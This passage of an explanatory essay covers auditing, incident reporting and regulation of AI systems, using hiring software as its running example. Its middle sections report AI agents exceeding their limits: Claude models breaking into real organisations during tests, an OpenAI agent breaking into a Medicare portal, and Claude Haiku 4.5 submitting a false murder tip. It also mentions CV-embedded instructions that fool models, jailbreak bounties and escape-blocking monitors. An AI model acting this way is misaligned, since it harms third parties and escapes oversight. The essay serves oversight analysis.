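- the CV as the model received it, after the vendor's software had removed the name
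- the exact version of the model, and the instructions and settings in force that day
- the score, the rank and the other people on the shortlist
- which CVs the recruiter opened, and when
- who approved that version, and on the strength of which tests

The second item is often missing when a company rents its model. Developers commonly offer a model under a general name that always points to the newest version, so a log with only that name doesn't show which model ranked her. The vendor should request a fixed version and record it. It should also save the output, since the developer may withdraw the model before anyone tries to rerun the case.

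Complete logs are of little use if nobody can find the right entry. In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

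The search had missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to decide where to look, and the agent overlooked a set of records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the fourth case only when it gathered files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Because an outsider's request for files exposed the gap, the employer has a good reason to let its auditor choose which records to see.

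### When a number should stop the system

Logs can also show trouble as it happens, if someone has set a threshold for action in advance. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, do this with an error budget. They set a reliability target below 100%, and the budget is the amount of failure the target allows. A service with a 99.9% target may fail for 0.1% of a 30-day month, or about 43 minutes. Developers can release new features until the budget runs out, after which they stop releasing and work on reliability.

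How fast a service uses up its error budget also matters. Google's engineers recommend an urgent alert when a service uses 2% of its monthly budget in one hour. There are 720 hours in 30 days, so at that rate the service is failing 14.4 times as fast as the budget allows.

An error budget would suit the employer's promise to answer challenges within ten working days. Suppose the employer aims to keep the promise 95% of the time and receives 200 challenges a quarter (invented figures). Its budget is then ten late answers a quarter. If five are late in the first week, someone should find out why immediately. Once an eleventh answer is late, the vendor stops changing the system and the employer moves staff to answering challenges.

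A budget doesn't suit the ban on discrimination, because the employer can't set a number of women it may reject for their sex. A threshold can still prompt an investigation, but a low impact ratio may be due to chance. The next table gives the approximate chance that the measured ratio falls below 0.80 if, as before, 1,000 men and 800 women apply each year, with 30% of the men shortlisted.

| How often the employer calculates the ratio | If women and men have equal chances | If the true ratio is 0.73 |
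|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 19% | 62% |
| Quarterly | 7% | 70% |
| Yearly | 0.1% | 86% |

With a monthly check, a perfectly fair system has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and recruiters will soon learn to ignore the alarms. A yearly check is far more reliable but lets an unfair system run for a year. The employer could use both. If the monthly figure is low, someone would read a sample of rejected CVs. If the figure is low over a longer period, the employer would suspend the system until someone has explained why.

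*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) argues that constant measurement should replace occasional audits, because auditors can't keep up with AI agents that start, act and disappear within minutes. It cites cybersecurity, where companies moved from yearly checklists to continuous monitoring of their controls. It proposes linking each legal duty to a claim, a control and a piece of evidence that software can mark as a success or a failure. If a control fails, the claim that depends on it fails too.

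Lupo and colleagues compared thirteen existing frameworks for auditing AI and found that none had the automation this requires. Their own framework scored well, but they designed the benchmark. With this approach, the employer could learn within minutes that the name filter has stopped, but not whether a preference for applicants without career breaks is lawful.

### Reports from outsiders

Developers learn of some faults only when an outsider reports them. In April 2026 somebody tipped off Anthropic that contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. The company closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web, but the gap had been open for several weeks.

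Security engineers handle reports of software flaws through a standard procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and both publish the details when the fix is ready or a deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. Many companies also pay finders through a bug bounty.

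A flaw in a language model fits this procedure less well than a software bug, for three reasons.

First, a flaw in an AI system is harder to reproduce than an ordinary software bug, which usually reappears when someone repeats the same steps on the same version. A hidden instruction in a CV might fool the model in only three attempts out of ten. A vendor who tries it once will then wrongly dismiss the report 70% of the time, and needs nine attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work. The developer may also have changed the model before the vendor finishes testing.

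Responsibility for a fix is also harder to assign. The AI developer could train the model to ignore instructions in CVs, the vendor could remove hidden text, and the employer could accept applications only through a form. Each can reasonably ask one of the others to act. The same trick may also work on other developers' models, so someone who reports it to only one company may leave the others exposed.

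Finally, an AI model is harder to patch. A developer who retrains a model to resist one trick may also change its answers to unrelated questions, so the employer has to repeat its tests after the repair.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a version of the procedure for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to every company it concerns. The legal protection matters because many companies' terms of use forbid the tests needed to find flaws, and researchers can lose their accounts for running them.

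Bounties for AI are still narrower than this proposal. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on a range of questions. Both bounties covered questions about biological weapons. An applicant who showed that the ranking system marks people down for career breaks would have no such programme to report to. The employer could provide one cheaply by publishing an address for complaints about the software and promising not to penalise applicants for reporting problems.

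### Near misses and breaches

People inside an organisation often see a fault first, but may keep quiet to avoid blame. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but had no established way to warn other airlines' pilots.

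The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes in confidence. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension, unless there was a crime or an accident.

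The system has received more than two million reports. They show what kinds of danger exist but not how common each is, since nobody knows how many people don't report what they see. Flying also became safer for many other reasons over the same decades, so the system's effect is hard to measure.

Without such a system, the maker of a product may be the only one who knows that separate accidents are related. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. After one of the later accidents, the manufacturer told the hospital that it knew of no others. Kroll and colleagues use the case to show how overconfidence in a design leads people to discount reports of harm. A vendor of hiring software could discover that a new instruction makes it rank women lower, correct it before any shortlist goes out, and tell nobody. Another vendor may make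 the same mistake without noticing.

European privacy law requires an organisation that learns of a personal data breach to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected, so that they can protect themselves, for example by changing a password. Having to disclose breaches also gives companies a reason to prevent them.

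Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti measured the effect of such laws in a 2011 study. US states had adopted them at different times, so the researchers could compare identity theft reports in states with and without a law between 2002 and 2009. They estimated that the laws, which require telling people after their data has been taken, reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by a modest 6.1% on average. The true effect may be larger, because people who receive a notice are more likely to detect a theft and report it.

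### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of the company's internal work. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, though the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

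On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form and claimed that it might have seen someone near the scene. The police found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

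The table sets both beside the three break-ins that Anthropic found in July.

| | Medicare portal | False murder tip | Anthropic's three break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happened | 19 June | 18 July | From April |
| The company found it | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later | 24 July, about three months after the earliest |
| It told those affected | 10 September, 29 days after that | 7 October, 9 days after that | 27 July, 3 days after that (one could not be reached at first) |

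The date on which Anthropic found the tip comes from *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), published by Novaknown, a small news site. If that date is right, nobody at Anthropic knew of the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days before the police heard of it. A 72-hour deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would have shortened only the last nine days.

The companies had the logs but did not read them in time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began a review of billions of past runs and found the Medicare breach. Its disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to begin its own search two days later, which is how shared near-miss reports are meant to work in aviation.

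*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports a different cause for OpenAI's month of silence: the company wanted to give the government a full account and took time to investigate. It has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. European breach law deals with this conflict between speed and completeness by letting organisations send what they know within the deadline and add the rest later.

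OpenAI also treated the matter as the wrong kind of event. It emailed an address where the public can report security weaknesses and described a "security vulnerability", which would have been reasonable for a researcher who had only noticed a flaw. But OpenAI's own agent had already used the flaw to get in, so the agency had a break-in to investigate as well as a flaw to fix. Staff read the email the next day in a routine check of the inbox, and Information Age reports that it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

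Neither case fits existing breach law well. Such laws generally cover personal data, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had taken any. A false tip isn't a data breach, although it could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on someone. Each company therefore largely decided for itself what to report. OpenAI did not count the failed attempt on the first health agency as reportable, because it "seemed consistent with public access". According to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), the White House ordered AI companies in October to report security incidents, which may leave them less discretion.

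Both incidents also happened during internal training or testing, so a rule that covered only released products would have missed them. The limits Anthropic set for its test were also incomplete. It had told the model never to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company. A monitor that enforced those instructions exactly might have allowed the tip.

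Both companies have since added controls that act while a model is running. OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it will work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such behaviour. It now gives models in these research settings saved copies of web pages instead of live access, and says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare breach and alerted staff. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. After the false tip, Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

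An outsider could check OpenAI's statement about its monitoring. An evaluator could run the current monitor on the log of 19 June, and on altered versions in which the agent takes a different route to the same data, and measure how long an alert takes to reach a person.

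## Making the checks compulsory

An employer that finds these checks expensive, or fears what they would reveal, can skip most of them unless they are compulsory. A law can require them by prescribing a technique, setting an outcome, requiring a process for managing risk, or making the operator argue its own case to a regulator.

### Techniques, outcomes and processes

Since April 2024, British law has banned makers of internet-connected consumer goods from giving every unit the same default password. An inspector can check this by comparing two units. To write such a rule, a regulator must know in advance which technique works, and the rule fails when that knowledge is wrong or out of date. For years many organisations made their staff change passwords every few months, a practice NIST had encouraged in 2003. In 2017 NIST advised against it, because people who must keep changing passwords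 tend to choose weak ones. If a hiring law prescribed only the first-name test, vendors could pass it and still mark people down for career breaks.

American health privacy law lets an organisation choose between a prescribed technique and a required outcome before it shares patients' data as anonymous. It can delete 18 listed kinds of detail, such as names and telephone numbers, or have an expert determine that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is "very small". The expert can account for a disease so rare that it identifies the patient even after the 18 deletions. But a regulator who sets an outcome has to be able to measure it, and the law gives no number for "very small". Companies can also improve the measurement without improving the result, as Volkswagen did with its exhaust tests. An employer could meet a minimum impact ratio by adding women to each shortlist by hand, while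 leaving a biased ranking in place.

Under the third approach, companies must manage a risk but can choose how. The US Federal Trade Commission requires mortgage brokers and other financial companies to put a qualified person in charge of data security, assess their risks in writing and test their controls. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in 2003 that such rules suit problems where companies differ too much for one technique to work for all of them and the outcome is hard to measure. Discrimination by hiring software meets both conditions. The regulator then has to be able to tell whether a company's process works or has only been documented.

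Some of the best evidence on this approach concerns pollution. In a 2007 study, Lori Bennear compared factories in US states that required pollution-prevention plans with factories in states that did not. Toxic releases fell by about 30% more in the states that required plans, although most of these states let the factory decide whether to carry out its plan. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because the factories had by then made the cheap improvements.

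### Piper Alpha and the duty to argue a case

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the British North Sea removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. That evening another pump failed, and the night shift started the first one without knowing the valve was missing. Gas then exploded, probably after leaking past the plate. The walls between the platform's modules could resist fire but not a blast. The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers in the water.

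The night shift should have learned about the valve through the permit system, but the public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen found that staff routinely failed to follow that system. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before, and Cullen thought the inspection was too superficial to test how the company managed safety. The inspector worked for the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production.

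Cullen recommended in 1990 that every operator be required to present a safety case, and Parliament's regulations followed in 1992. The operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show how it controls them, and show that people would have a refuge where they could survive until they can escape. It may not operate until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, accepts the case, and it must then follow the procedures the case describes. Since 1996, operators have also needed independent specialists to examine safety-critical equipment.

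This approach is the most demanding for a regulator, because its engineers must notice what an operator has left out. It fails when the operator writes the safety case for show and nobody reads it critically, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft.

Disasters are too rare to show whether the offshore regime works, but oil and gas leaks, which could start another such fire, are more frequent. The regulator counted more than 100 serious leaks a year around 2000, when it set the industry a target of halving them. It counted 61 in the year to March 2009 and 85 the year after. A change that large would happen by chance about one time in 20. The long decline is encouraging, but the campaign against leaks may have contributed as much to it as the safety cases did.

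Between 2004 and 2007, inspectors visited nearly 100 installations and found widespread problems with the maintenance of safety-critical equipment, even though the regulator had accepted the installations' safety cases. Accepting a well-argued safety case evidently did not ensure that the equipment was maintained, so inspectors still had to check it in person.

### When a duty becomes paperwork

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by American employers but gave little guidance on how to prevent it. In a 1992 study of 346 organisations, the sociologist Lauren Edelman found that many had responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Employers could do this without changing how they hired, which is known as symbolic compliance. In 2011, Edelman and colleagues reported on more than 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They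 found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as a sign of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, so employers' idea of compliance had begun to shape the law.

Some of these structures do have an effect. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that training managers about diversity did little to raise the share of women and Black people in management. Making a person or committee responsible for the result raised it more. If a law accepts either as proof of effort, more organizations will choose the training, because it is easier to buy.

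The legal scholar Ari Waldman sees symbolic compliance in privacy law too. *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman's 2020 article, describes companies that treat impact assessments as checklists and buy software marketed as making them compliant. Their staff come to see privacy law as a way to protect the company from lawsuits.

Bamberger and Mulligan drew a more hopeful conclusion from interviews with chief privacy officers at leading American companies, published in 2011. The Federal Trade Commission could act against any "unfair or deceptive" practice, and nobody knew exactly what it would object to next. Companies therefore gave their privacy officers more authority and a say in new products, to anticipate trouble. Bamberger and Mulligan later compared the United States with four European countries and found strong privacy officers in Germany as well, but weaker ones in France and Spain,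 where privacy staff spent more time on forms for the regulator.

The disagreement may arise partly because they interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers with a reputation as leaders, who had reason to describe their work as influential. Waldman also spoke to engineers, many of whom said privacy staff had little part in their designs. A vague duty probably strengthens the officer in a company that fears the enforcer and produces paperwork in one that doesn't. An inspector could find out which has happened at the vendor by picking ten recent changes to the ranking software and asking who reviewed each one. The inspector would need to pick them from the software's own change records, because the officer's files would show only the changes that reached the officer.

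### The European Union's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's mechanisms come from product safety law. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Its vendor will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, examine its training data for bias, keep technical documents and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that it meets these requirements.

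Vendors of hiring software make this assessment themselves. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises the Act for relying on most providers to assess their own systems, and notes an exception for AI in products such as medical devices, which need an outside assessment. It cites scholars who doubt that companies have the independence or the understanding of public values to judge such risks, and others who think regulators have no realistic alternative because the companies have far more expertise and money.

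The Act specifies only in general terms what a vendor must achieve. Seth and Sankarapu point to its rule that overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. The rule sets no test of whether an explanation is accurate, so a vendor could give the recruiter a coloured diagram that explains little about why a CV ranked low.

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to fill in such details. Once the EU publishes one in its Official Journal, a system that follows it counts as complying with the matching parts of the Act unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing revised in October 2026. By then only one standard had appeared, on how providers should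 manage quality.

The delay was one reason why EU legislators amended the Act in 2026. They moved the date for hiring software and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Without the amendment, vendors would have had to guess what the Act required of them. The postponement disadvantages job applicants, who have to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws until December 2027. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment only postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and left excessive demands in place.

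### Engineers who settle questions of rights

The European standards bodies are private associations. Companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, while trade unions and groups that represent applicants often can't. This imbalance matters little for a standard on plug sizes, but it matters for the AI Act's standards because they also have to deal with discrimination.

Suppose a committee drafts a standard on bias in hiring software. If the standard sets a minimum impact ratio of 0.80, engineers will have decided how much inequality is acceptable, a limit that EU legislators and courts have avoided setting as a number. If it only requires vendors to choose a suitable measure and write down why, each vendor will set that limit for itself and can still claim the presumption of conformity.

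Public bodies keep some control, since the Commission can refuse to publish a standard and governments can object to one. The presumption covers only the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public should have free access to harmonised standards on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. But a vendor that follows the standard will have a persuasive document to show a judge, and Edelman's research suggests that judges may give it too much weight.

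Engineers are well placed to specify how to calculate an impact ratio and how many applicants the calculation needs, but a public authority that must consult applicants and unions could decide which ratio requires an explanation. The authority could change that threshold without waiting for the committee.

### California, Congress and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires developers of the most advanced models to keep their own promises. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so it does not cover discrimination in hiring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's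 SB 53* explains that developers must also publish a report before releasing a model, and that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required yearly outside audits.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A cautious developer could also promise very little and keep that promise. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but agrees that California needs stronger outside evaluation. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with similar duties, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

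South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, covers more ordinary uses, including recruitment. Operators of such "high-impact" systems must have a plan for managing risks, explain results as far as technically possible, provide human oversight and keep records. The law encourages outside certification but doesn't require it. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

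Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table shows what evidence each law or bill would require.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Evidence that would satisfy it | Who checks |
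|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, hiring software | Applies from December 2027 | Risk records, technical documents, logs and a signed declaration | The vendor, and national authorities afterwards |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force | Model evaluations, attack tests and incident reports | The Commission's AI Office |
| SB 53 | In force | A published framework, reports, and conduct that matches them | California's Attorney General, after the event |
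| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force, fines on hold at first | A risk plan, explanations, oversight and records | The science ministry |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests against standards set by government | Government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | An outside assessment good enough for approval before release | Independent verification organisations and the regulator |
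| FRONTIER Act | Bill | An outside assessment, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

The bills differ most over who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. But verifiers chosen by developers would have the same reason to be lenient as the factory auditors in Gujarat. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading developers, so government testers might be faster and more independent. It adds that a rule against releasing untested models can be enforced only as well as the agency's staff and tools allow. In September 2026 a coalition that included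 Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and government-set standards.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, since it would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders much sooner.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep the first promise by hiring an auditor on the last day, before any audit has started.

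A law can be easier to enforce if it requires less. Seth and Sankarapu compared the evidence that seven AI policies presume with the evidence outside checkers can obtain. The gap was widest for SB 53, because checkers rarely get the access to models they need to judge claims about catastrophic abilities. South Korea's law and the EU's rules for the most capable models were in the middle. Singapore's voluntary AI Verify scheme had the smallest gap because it turns principles into specific tests and questionnaires, though it still could not establish that a model has no hidden objective.

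### Buyers, courts and insurers

A large customer can demand checks without waiting for a legislature. The US Defense Department has required many of its suppliers to follow NIST's security controls since the end of 2017, but at first it mostly relied on them to report their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general examined a sample of contractors and found that they applied the controls inconsistently. The department responded with a programme of assessments, some by outsiders, which it began writing into contracts in November 2025. Contract clauses, like laws, therefore need enforcement. Small buyers also have little bargaining power. A city government could insist that its auditor see the vendor's instructions to the model before it buys ranking software, but a company with 40 staff probably could not.

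Liability works through the threat of paying for harm. Suppose a yearly check costs an employer $50,000 and prevents hiring discrimination that would otherwise do $2 million of damage in one year out of 20. If the victims always sued and won, the check would save the employer an average of $100,000 a year in damages. If only one victim in ten did so, it would save $10,000, less than it costs, and the employer would have no financial reason to run it. The lower figure is more realistic because rejected applicants rarely learn how they ranked.

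Evidence from medicine is also discouraging. In 2020, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice law, most of which found no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. Insurance usually pays the damages, and doctors' premiums depend little on their own records, which weakens the incentive to provide better care.

The law can strengthen that incentive by giving checks a role in court. Under California rules in force since October 2025, a court hearing a claim about discriminatory hiring software can consider whether the employer tested it for bias. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years. In the EU, member states must apply a revised directive on defective products, which includes software, from 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose. The directive covers injury,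 damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination.

Vendors can be sued as well as employers. Derek Mobley, a job seeker, sued the software company Workday for discrimination, saying its software had helped employers reject more than 100 of his applications. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, vendors will find it harder to leave testing to their customers.

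AI developers also face claims under laws much older than the technology. In November 2026 California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over incidents such as its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and asked for damages and a court order. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that the claims rest on public nuisance and unfair competition. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Courts do not always accept common practice as an excuse. In a 1932 American case, a tugboat company had to pay for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

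Insurers could in principle make checks a condition of cover, since they pay for the failures. Many began to ask for stronger login security after heavy losses from ransomware around 2020. But researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had so far improved security less than people had hoped. Insurers need data on past losses to tell which checks work, and they have little for AI. They can also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026, standard wording became available in the United States for insurers that want to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

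### What an effective regulator needs

Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 employers use ranking software and a regulator has 20 inspectors, each of whom can examine ten employers a year. They could examine each employer about once a century. Britain's offshore regulator can read a safety case for each installation because it oversees only a few hundred. A hiring regulator would do better to examine the vendors with the most customers first, then visit a random sample of employers to see how they use the software. Its teams would need employment lawyers and statisticians as well as engineers, because the hardest questions about the ranking system concern what counts as discrimination.

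Inspectors also need access before anything has gone wrong. California's Attorney General served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), but only after the Hugging Face attack. An inspector with routine access to a hiring system could submit test CVs to the live system, choose which logs to read, and talk to the vendor's staff without a manager present. The regulator would also need a register of users, which New York City lacks.

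Penalties have to be large enough for companies to notice. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulator also needs options between a fine and a ban, because it will hesitate to shut down a product that thousands of employers rely on. It could order the vendor to repeat a test, return to an earlier version, or stop ranking applicants for one kind of job.

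Taxpayers need not fund these checks. Britain's offshore regulator charges operators for the hours its staff spend assessing their safety cases and inspecting their platforms, and operators cannot choose their inspectors.
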